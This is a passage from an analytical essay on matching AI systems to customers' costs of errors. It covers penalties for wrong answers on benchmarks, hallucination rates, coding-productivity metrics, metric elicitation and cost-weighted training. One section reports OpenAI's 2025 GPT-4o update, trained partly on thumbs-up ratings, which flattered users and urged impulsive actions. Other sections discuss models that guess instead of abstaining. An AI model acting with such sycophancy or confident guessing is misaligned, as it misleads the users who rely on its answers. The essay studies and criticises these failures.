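The higher accuracy of o4-mini came from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. Users are better off with o4-mini only if they lose less than about a twelfth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Neither model is reliable enough on questions this hard for the user with the 80% threshold.

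### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question state the penalty for a wrong answer, for example by telling the model that a mistake loses 3 points, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Without a stated penalty, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right. A model that is told the penalty could guess freely for one user and hold back for another.

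The *Nature* paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, all four models scored higher if they were told about the penalty, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, the models abstained more but still answered too often. All four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

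In another test, models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed, which is a simple way to reduce hallucinations. This lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary grading (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a vendor that judged by accuracy would have rejected the method. The same method raised every model's score when the grading included stated penalties.

Other tests suggest that models follow stated penalties poorly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and also telling them to use their confidence to avoid it did not help. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to pass on a four-option question whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. They passed more often as the threshold rose, but Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is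 Not Threshold Compliance* that GPT-4o passed on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. It should have passed on none, since the most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right.

Moon's own experiments, on 12 versions of four small open models, separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A buyer who saw only the 91% figure might think the models were being careful, when they were mostly reacting to the extra line.

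Moon also had a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to release each answer. The program released an answer only if the model's estimate of its own correctness, adjusted using questions with known answers, exceeded the threshold. This worked clearly better at a threshold of 50%, where the program released 46% of answers and 71% of those were right. But when Moon used one set of questions to adjust the estimates for another set, the program sometimes did worse than abstaining every time. Customers who want such a filter therefore need test questions that resemble their own, much as hospitals need their own patients' records to set a sepsis threshold.

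Another option is to train a model to follow the threshold. One model that Moon trained this way answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but more than 90% once the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt one model has the capacity to handle every penalty for wrong answers, and sets out a method for training one to do so.

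If a model reliably followed a stated threshold, users could adapt it to their own losses with one sentence, and accuracy-driven training would not meet the third condition of the test for a specification failure. This evidence suggests that most users can't do that, but the results come from small models or ones that vendors have since replaced, so the newest models may do better.

### How often current models guess

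Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models' recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

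Vendors differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 late that month, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. All these vendors face the same accuracy-based leaderboards, so the grading encourages them to build models that guess but does not force them to.

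Used alone, the hallucination rate is no better a guide than accuracy. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, and one that answered 99 questions correctly and got the hundredth wrong would have a rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which suits a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one (a penalty of 1). Combining the published figures gives approximate counts for three models.

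| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| Partial or no answer | 10 | 17 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 50% | 11% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 48 | 54 |
| Points with a penalty of 4 | −20 | −4 | 40 |

In the October results, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Carbon has the highest net score, and Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Anthropic and Google could therefore each advertise a true figure that puts its own product first. For the user with the 80% threshold, Carbon gains 40 points per 100 questions, while using either of the two Claude models is worse than using no model. These figures probably exaggerate the danger in everyday use, since the firm removed questions that had become too easy for the models.

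### Who should prefer a model that guesses

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones, so it is better for anyone whose loss from a wrong answer is less than about half their gain from a right one. That describes people who can easily check an answer. A programmer who runs a suggested fix against good tests loses a minute if it fails, and someone trying to remember the name of a film will usually recognize it. A wrong answer about the capacity limit for a lift could do far more harm. In the *Nature* paper, this example shows why one penalty can't suit every question.

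The simple calculation ignores that abstaining can also cost money. Suppose the user with a penalty of 4 has to call an expert whenever the model says "I don't know", and the call costs as much as a right answer is worth. Answering is then better when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > −1, so the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. A customer-service business that pays staff to take over unanswered questions may rationally accept more guesses than a law firm that would have to look up the answer anyway, if the business also counts the shoppers it loses because of wrong answers.

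A vendor can't know all these costs. A general benchmark lets buyers compare products on the same questions, but the scores wouldn't be comparable if each vendor chose its own penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The *Nature* paper adds that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so questions without one are closer to normal use.

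These are good reasons to share a benchmark, but weaker reasons to report only one number from it. If vendors published the percentages of right, wrong and unanswered questions, each buyer could apply its own penalty, as in the table above. Buyers whose questions differ greatly from the benchmark's would still need to run their own tests, perhaps with graders they wrote themselves.

### Users' approval as an objective

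A vendor can ask users whether they liked an answer instead of estimating how much its errors harm them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

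OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not show how much harm the new signal did by itself.

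The tests before release also failed to stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn, so it was a poor check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

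A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading an answer. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may welcome encouragement and lose the money a year later, when nobody connects the loss to the chatbot. Resolution billing has the same weakness, since a conversation is counted as resolved before the customer learns what losses it caused. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, although people can remain satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

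OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good.

The episode comes close to meeting all three conditions for a specification failure. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its published guidelines discouraged it. It could have kept the earlier version, and few users would have known how to correct the new one. But ratings are still useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a vendor that ignored them would be replacing its users' judgement with its own. OpenAI's mistake was to give favorable ratings too much weight in training and then rely on users' reactions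 again when it approved the new model.

### More code and more software

Many companies judge AI coding tools by how much work developers produce with them. Developers record changes to code in small bundles called commits. They combine commits into pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes join the main program, and eventually package the program as a numbered release. Customers benefit only once the release is out.

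In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

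| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, but releases increased by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. A vendor that advertised lines of code would report a gain more than fifty times as large as the gain in releases.

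*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, ten months after the request, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The main estimate links an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the data cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

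The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Both are good signs that the extra work was real.

The two studies need not conflict, because they measure different stages. Both find that pull requests roughly doubled or more. He and colleagues did not measure releases, and a change can stay in a program without anyone using it. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that companies build for internal use. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since one release may contain far more improvements than another.

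The company also got past the human bottleneck by shifting much of the review work to automated reviewers, a change that its target did not measure. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If automated reviewers miss more faults than people do, the company may face more failures and repairs later. The count of reversals would not necessarily reflect this, because developers can patch a faulty change instead of reversing it.

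The vendor's income from the company grew much faster than the company's output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The tool could easily be worth the price, since $856 is small next to a programmer's salary. But to find out, the company would need to know what the extra pull requests were worth, and He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures this.

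Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring benefit, using data from four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The total number of new apps across the four has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

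## Finding out what errors cost a customer

Many customers may not know how much they lose from errors, just as the software company that doubled its pull requests may not know what the extra ones were worth. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) asked ten people how many times worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say how much worse with full confidence. The threshold rule requires that ratio, so researchers have looked for easier questions from which they can calculate it.

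### Choosing between two sets of errors

In metric elicitation, the customer compares outcomes instead of estimating costs. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians et al., 2019) proposes showing the customer two sets of error counts and asking which is better. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible cost ratios, and the next question divides the remaining range.

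Suppose customer Y does not know that its ratio is 50. The vendor first asks Y to choose between setting A of the screening tool (200 missed, 190 false alarms) and setting B (50 missed, 1,425 false alarms). Y picks B, so a miss must be worse for Y than 8.2 false alarms. The vendor then tries two more thresholds. Setting C, between A and B, misses 70 people and raises 905 false alarms. Setting D, below B, misses 35 and raises 2,325.

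| Question | False alarms per additional sick person found | Y's choice | What is known about Y's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 8.2 | B | Above 8.2 |
| C or B? | 26 | B | Above 26 |
| B or D? | 60 | B | Between 26 and 60 |

After three answers, the vendor can place Y's threshold between 1.6% and 3.7%. If the tool has only these four settings, the vendor can stop asking, because B is the best of them at every ratio from 26 to 60. Customer X would have picked A at the first question, and the vendor would have continued the search among ratios below 8.2.

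The published algorithm searches for the best threshold by dividing the range into four equal parts and calculating the errors that each of the five boundary thresholds would produce. The customer then compares the errors from each neighbouring pair. The customer's loss falls as the threshold approaches the best one and rises beyond it, so the answers show which half of the range to keep. Each halving takes four questions. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) reduces this to at most three.

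The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the precision. Making the answer ten times as precise takes three or four more halvings, or roughly a dozen more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate.

These results assume that the customer cares only about how many errors of each kind occur and, in the simplest version, that each additional error of a given kind adds the same amount to the loss. The vendor also needs probability estimates accurate enough to predict the errors each threshold would produce. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, relax the first assumption by letting the customer weigh errors against a model's price and speed, but they tested this on synthetic data.

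The customer must also answer consistently, except when two options are almost equally good. Mistakes on those close calls limit how precise the estimate can be, however many questions the vendor asks. The remaining imprecision shrinks with the square root of the smallest difference the customer can judge reliably, so halving that difference would reduce the imprecision by only about 30%.

### What happened when people tried it

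Ali and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the method with people. They split 699 breast cancer samples in half, trained a model on one half and counted its errors on the other at different thresholds. Their website showed two versions of the model side by side, each with its own threshold. A flow chart and a bar chart gave each version's results per 100 patients, above a button marked "I prefer this one". After some practice questions, the website searched for each subject's threshold by halving the range of possible values five times, which left a range no wider than 0.05. It then showed fifteen random pairs, without telling the subjects that the search had ended, to check whether the weights it had found predicted their choices.

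| Cost ratio implied by the weights | Subjects | Choices predicted correctly, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2 | 13, 15 |
| 7.0 | 3 | 13, 14, 14 |
| 6.1 | 3 | 13, 15, 15 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 13 |

Eight of these people would want setting A of the screening tool and two setting B. Ali and colleagues point out that the predictions, though they look good, had no baseline for comparison. Hiranandani's description of how the study drew the random pairs implies a rough baseline. Someone with a ratio of 7 who never made a mistake would agree with plain accuracy on about 80% of such pairs, and with the rule "always choose fewer missed cancers" on about 95%. The fifteen questions could therefore barely distinguish a ratio of 7 from an infinite one.

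The search is also coarse at high ratios, because every ratio above 19 falls in the bottom 5% of the range of thresholds. For the two subjects at 31, it narrowed the ratio only to between about 20 and 63.

Showing results per 100 patients also caused trouble, because some pairs looked identical after rounding. Hiranandani suggests using 10,000 patients or more. Rounding is a bigger problem when the disease is rare. Per 100 people, setting A misses 2 sick people and raises about 2 false alarms, while B misses 0.5 and raises about 14. If the 0.5 is rounded down to 0, B appears to raise 6 more false alarms for each additional sick person it finds. If it is rounded up to 1, B appears to raise 12. A customer who considers a missed case 8 times as bad as a false alarm would choose B in the first case and A in the second.

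All ten subjects were between 25 and 28 and had at least begun graduate school, and half reported no knowledge of health care. The results are therefore weak evidence of how doctors or hospital managers would answer.

A much larger study, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025), asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose between two imaginary job-matching models twenty times. Each question listed ten applicants with their race, expertise, actual hiring result and both models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants. The study used these choices to estimate how much each person cared about seven measures, including precision, specificity and three kinds of fairness, but it did not estimate cost ratios.

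Of the two largest groups, with 377 and 368 people, one favoured specificity at the expense of precision and the other did the reverse. Neither cared much about the fairness measures, which mattered only to the remaining 92 people. It is hard to tell what the two large groups wanted, because seven weights fitted to twenty choices can easily reflect chance, and because a false positive lowers both precision and specificity. The study shows that hundreds of people can complete twenty such comparisons, but not that their answers reveal stable costs.

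### Fairness and vague answers

The same kind of question can reveal how much a customer cares about gaps between groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that the customer judges a model by

(1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Their method first finds the weights on the errors, then the weights on the gaps, and finally λ. When every group has the same error rates the gaps vanish, so questions about such models reveal the error weights alone. A court that went through this process would have to reveal the trade-off that a fairness metric otherwise sets for it.

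Learning more detailed preferences takes more questions. A tool that chooses between five diagnoses can make 20 kinds of error, and each may need its own weight. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) allows the weight given to a gap to grow faster than the gap itself, and shows that the number of questions must grow roughly in proportion to the number of unknown weights. The paper tests the method on simulated customers.

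*How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) applies the halving idea to tools that can give several possible answers at once. One of its questions compares a tool that gives the single right answer 80% of the time with a more cautious one that does so 65% of the time and gives a pair containing the right answer another 20%. A user who prefers the cautious tool values a correct pair at more than three quarters of a correct single answer. The search needed few examples to find the right value, but the researchers had set that value themselves and no people took part.

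### Asking for a threshold

Doctors often ask more directly how many patients they would treat or test to find one real case. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the cost ratio is 9. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* starts from the patient's threshold instead. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below that, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

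This takes one question instead of fifteen, and the answer can go straight into the threshold rule, but it is easy to misapply. X's ratio of 5 means that it accepts up to six follow-ups per sick person found. That limit applies to the extra people whom setting B flags but setting A doesn't. Only one in 9.2 of them is sick, so A is the better setting for X. X could wrongly choose B by applying the limit to everyone B flags, since B needs only 4.2 follow-ups per sick person on average.

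Researchers can also report results at a range of thresholds, without asking anyone how bad each error is. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* calculates net benefit at thresholds from 0 to 95% and reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 30% threshold implies that it is 2.3 times as bad. Readers can then pick the row they prefer, much as they would in metric elicitation. The top of the wider range is less useful, since a 95% threshold implies that a missed case is only a nineteenth as bad as a false alarm.

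### Gambles and accounts

A standard gamble measures how bad an outcome is by the risk someone would take to avoid it. If a patient would accept a 5% risk of death to avoid a missed cancer, but only a 0.1% risk to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, the missed cancer is fifty times as bad as the biopsy. The method assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) notes that real decisions may not follow that rule. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the second answer, since 0.2% instead of 0.1% would reduce it to 25.

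Businesses whose errors mainly cost money can calculate their ratio from their accounts. In the earlier retail example, a shopper who gives up costs $20 in lost business and a conversation with staff costs $6. Leaving out the vendor's fee, the AI agent should hand over to a human when the chance that the shopper will give up exceeds 6/20, or 30%. Failing to hand over a shopper who then gives up costs a net $14, because the handover would have cost $6. An unnecessary handover costs $6, so the ratio is 14 to 6. A manager who used 20 to 6 instead would get a threshold of 6/26, or 23%, and hand over too many conversations.

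Medical evidence can also replace some of the guesswork. The guide to decision curves describes a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as bad. The drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack exceeds 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5% and the cost ratio would rise from 9 to 19, even if nobody's values changed. A ratio that a hospital worked out before a new treatment arrived may therefore be out of date.

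A customer's financial accounts leave out any harm the customer does not pay for, such as most of what a clinic's patient suffers from a missed diagnosis.

### What past decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell study inverse decision theory, which infers people's costs from decisions they have already made. If a doctor follows up every patient whose chance of disease is 3% or more and nobody whose chance is 1.5% or less, the doctor is treating a missed case as between about 32 and 66 times as costly as an unnecessary follow-up. This estimate doesn't depend on how anyone words a question. Laidlaw and Russell argue that it may be more accurate than asking, because people can find it hard to judge options that are only described to them and may choose differently in practice.

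Only decisions near the threshold show how someone weighs one error against another. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so we can't learn how someone weighs freedom against public health from that decision. We can learn it from their decision about a traveller who has symptoms but no test result. If every case were clear-cut, no method could infer the losses from the decisions.

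For a decision-maker who makes the best use of the evidence, the number of decisions needed is at most

ln(2/δ) / *s*,

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and *s* is the share of cases that fall within the desired margin on each side of the threshold. If 1% of cases fall just above the threshold and 1% just below, 369 decisions give 95% confidence. Halving the margin roughly doubles the number. Metric elicitation would need only one more round of questions, because it can choose which cases to ask about.

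Real doctors may ignore some of the evidence. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same number of decisions is enough under mild conditions. But if the observer has to work out what the doctor looks at, the number grows with the square of the precision, and in some cases the costs cannot be recovered at all. An observer who knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal cannot determine the threshold, even with unlimited data.

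Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows each patient's true chance of disease. A hospital would have to estimate that chance, perhaps with the same tool it wants to adjust. If the tool gave 6% to patients whose true chance was 3%, the doctor's threshold would look twice as high as it was.

Even a perfect decision-maker's choices reveal only the ratio of the two costs, not their size. A clinic that loses $100 from a false alarm and $5,000 from a miss will make the same decisions as one that loses $1 and $50. Past decisions can therefore help a vendor set a threshold, but not decide how much to compensate a customer for a miss.

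The method can also uncover unequal treatment. If a doctor's decisions imply one threshold for insured patients and another for uninsured ones, the doctor is weighing the same errors differently for the two groups. A vendor that built those thresholds into its product would reproduce the inequality.

### Whose answer to use

People in the same organisation may give different answers. In defending its sepsis alarm, Epic said that rapid response teams would want a lower threshold than attending physicians and nurses. The manager who signs the contract may never have to answer an alert. Job titles do not always predict preferences, though. In Yokota and Nakao's survey, employers split 47% to 43% between two opposing groups, and employees split 43% to 45%.

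Averaging the answers does not settle the disagreement, because the result depends on whether the vendor averages cost ratios or thresholds. The mean cost ratio of Ali and colleagues' ten subjects is 10.5, which favours setting B of the screening tool. Their mean threshold is 15.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 5.5 and favours setting A. Two subjects with very high ratios cause the difference. If the whole group had to share one setting, someone would have to decide how much weight to give those two.

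Ali and colleagues' subjects also wanted more information before they answered, such as the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm, the side effects of treatment and the stage of the cancer. The website did not provide these details, so the subjects had to imagine them. Each subject went through the search once, so the study cannot show how much a fuller description would have changed their ratios.

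The people affected often have no say. In the guide to decision curves, a doctor's threshold reflects a conversation with the patient, since someone with young children may fear a missed cancer more than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. A hospital that sets one threshold for everybody loses that information. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo suggest that an internet company could have its whole user population judge two models, by giving each model to a different group and seeing which group engages more. That includes more people, but engagement has the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training.

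### Overstated costs and busy staff

A customer that buys a tool only for itself has little reason to exaggerate. If Y claimed a ratio of 300, an honest vendor would tell it to follow up everyone, and Y would lose 5,575 more than under setting B.

Customers that share a setting have more to gain from misreporting their costs. Suppose X and Y are clinics in the same group, and the vendor picks whichever of A and B has the lower total loss. If both clinics answer honestly, the total is 11,380 for A and 5,600 for B, so the vendor picks B, although X would prefer A. If X claims that each false alarm costs it six units instead of one, the totals become 12,330 for A and 12,725 for B, and the vendor switches to A. X's real loss falls by 485 and Y's rises by 6,265.

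X could not have done this by lying only about the cost of a miss, since B has the lower total whatever miss cost X claims. It had to inflate the cost of a false alarm relative to Y's. Neither comparisons nor past decisions can check that claim, because they show only the ratio between each clinic's own costs. The vendor would need outside evidence, such as how many staff hours each clinic spends on a false alarm. A contract that compensates customers for each miss gives them a similar reason to exaggerate.

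Even an honest answer can go out of date within a week. When Y's clinic has free appointments, a false alarm costs one unit. When it is full, each false alarm takes an appointment from another patient and might cost ten. Y's ratio then falls from 50 to 5, and A becomes the better setting. The cost can also rise within a day, as the first false alarms use up the free appointments and later ones displace patients. Simple metric elicitation assumes that every false alarm costs the same. The quadratic version can represent rising costs, but Y has to answer more questions.

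Workload also makes past decisions a less reliable guide to how serious a customer considers each kind of error. A doctor who admits only patients with a risk above 20% may consider a needless admission a serious error, or may have no free beds. The doctor's records look the same in both cases unless the hospital also recorded how full the ward was.

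## Getting a customer's costs into the system

Suppose customer Y has answered the vendor's questions and settled on a cost ratio of 50. The vendor can leave the model alone and use the ratio to set a threshold, or it can train the model with the ratio, which penalizes misses more heavily from the start. Autor and colleagues tested the premise that the second option is better because it lets the customer's costs shape what the model learns. They call this the aligned learning premise, and they found that it failed in both applications they tested.

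### Setting the threshold after training

If the vendor supplies a calibrated score, X and Y can share one model and apply their own thresholds of 1/6 and 1/51. If a customer's costs change, it only has to change its threshold.

Calibration also lets customers budget. Gopalan and colleagues call this property "no surprises", meaning that a customer's actual average loss equals the loss it would calculate from the probabilities alone. With the version of the screening tool that reports 61%, 10.8% or 0.6%, X can add up the errors it should expect at its threshold and calculate a loss of 1,190 before anyone knows any patient's outcome. It can then compare the tool's benefit with its price.

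A hospital can use past cases to correct probabilities that are wrong for its own patients. A standard method, isotonic regression, replaces scores with observed frequencies while keeping people in the same order of risk. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one such correction does nearly as well on each customer's own loss as the best order-preserving correction for that loss. A hospital therefore doesn't need a separate correction for each department.

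But as the health-risk score showed, no threshold can fix a ranking based on the wrong outcome. A threshold also can't recover a distinction the model never learned, which is the best reason to consider including costs in training.

### Weighting errors in training

To train for Y, the vendor multiplies the penalty for each sick person by 50. Copying every sick person's record 50 times in the training data has much the same effect. The model then inflates its predictions. If a group's true chance of disease is *q* and the weight is *w*, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

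*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

This is the two-class case of a formula that Autor and colleagues derive for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to one. They studied a weight of 99, which gives these predictions:

| True probability | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted prediction | 9% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

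The predicted probability passes 50% when the true probability passes 1%, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 99. The customer can then accept whichever class the model rates more likely.

But the output is no longer a probability, so other customers can't use it as one. If the vendor trains the screening tool with Y's weight of 50, its three probabilities become about 99%, 86% and 24%. If X applies its usual 17% threshold to these figures, it flags all 10,000 people and loses 9,500 instead of 1,190. X could invert the formula to recover the probabilities, but only if the vendor discloses the weight.

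A less obvious problem, according to Autor and colleagues, is that the loss function shapes how a model learns to tell cases apart as well as how it chooses what to do about them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, so a distinction that barely reduces it has little influence on what the model learns.

Suppose a model can't yet tell apart a group of X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. It could learn a feature that splits the group into halves with pneumonia rates of 10% and 90%. Under ordinary log loss, this lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325, a gain of 0.368. With a 99 to 1 weighting, scaled so that the two weights average one, the gain is only 0.017. As the table shows, the weighted predictions for the two halves are 92% and 99.9%, so separating them hardly changes the output. Multiplying both weights by a constant wouldn't help, because engineers would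 have to compensate by making each training step smaller.

The weight does not weaken learning everywhere. If the model could split a group with a 1% rate into halves with rates of 0.1% and 1.9%, the gain would be 0.0057 with the weighting and 0.0050 without it. Weighting therefore shifts learning towards cases near the customer's threshold. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting could provide the best incentives when the early stages of learning are very easy.

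### X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues tested weighted training with a deep neural network on chest X-rays and with a vision transformer on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs. In most tests they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one model with the weights and another without them, then applied the formula to the unweighted model's predictions. They ran each comparison five times.

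The table gives the averages. Weighted loss is what weighted training is meant to minimize. Classification utility gives credit for correct decisions, with 99 times as much for the emphasised class. In the row for rarity, the class weights are instead inversely proportional to how common each class was.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
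|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy lung tissue) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| X-ray classes weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (10 classes of photograph) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
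| Maple tree (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every row, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats, even though weighted training used that loss as its objective. In every row except infiltration, the worst run of later adjustment beat the best run of weighted training.

Utility rose much less, by 5.8% for pneumonia, 4% for the rarity weighting, 2.3% for pneumothorax, and less than 1% or not at all in the other four tests. Better probabilities change a decision only if they move a case across a threshold. Utility is closer to the losses a customer bears, so weighted training did little practical harm in most of these tests.

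Vendors who drop the weights still have to adjust the predictions, because unadjusted, unweighted predictions did worse than weighted training. Autor and colleagues cite this result against the simpler explanation that unweighted estimates are just statistically more precise. If precision were the only reason, the unweighted model should have done better even without adjustment.

The evidence is limited to two image datasets, and nearly all of it uses a single cost ratio. The researchers kept standard training settings, so a vendor might get more from weighted training by tuning them for the weights. They also used the test data to choose which version of each model to keep from training, which inflates both methods' results. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so many images probably had true probabilities in the low range where weighting does not weaken learning, and the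 two-class argument may not fully explain the pneumonia result.

In 2001 Elkan conjectured that putting costs into training might make little difference. Autor and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with earlier studies of two-class problems, and they suspect the harm grows with the complexity of the task. For a yes-or-no screening tool, the best argument for a threshold may be that it is easier to change.

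### Training on the decision itself

Decision-focused learning goes further than weighting and scores a model only by the decisions that follow from its forecasts. Liu defines decision loss as the true cost of the action chosen using the forecast, minus the true cost of the best action. Suppose the motorway takes 60 minutes and a back road turns out to take 55. A forecast that sends the driver down the motorway has a decision loss of 5 minutes, whether it predicted 61 minutes for the back road or 200. For the screening tool, the decision loss is given by the customer's loss table.

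When a model is too simple, the version that gives the best forecasts may not lead to the best decisions. Suppose the vendor can build only a tool that sorts people into two risk groups and reports the disease rate in each. The vendor can divide the groups where setting A does or where setting B does.

| | Divide at A | Divide at B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities reported | 61% and 2.1% | 24% and 0.6% |
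| Average log loss (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| Loss to X | 1,190 | 1,675 |
| Loss to Y | 9,500 | 3,925 |

Dividing at A gives the better forecast, so a vendor that trains on log loss divides there, and Y has to follow up everyone. Training on Y's decision loss, or on log loss with a weight of 50, would produce the version divided at B. If the vendor can instead report three groups, training on ordinary log loss keeps all three, and X and Y both get the decisions they want from a single model.

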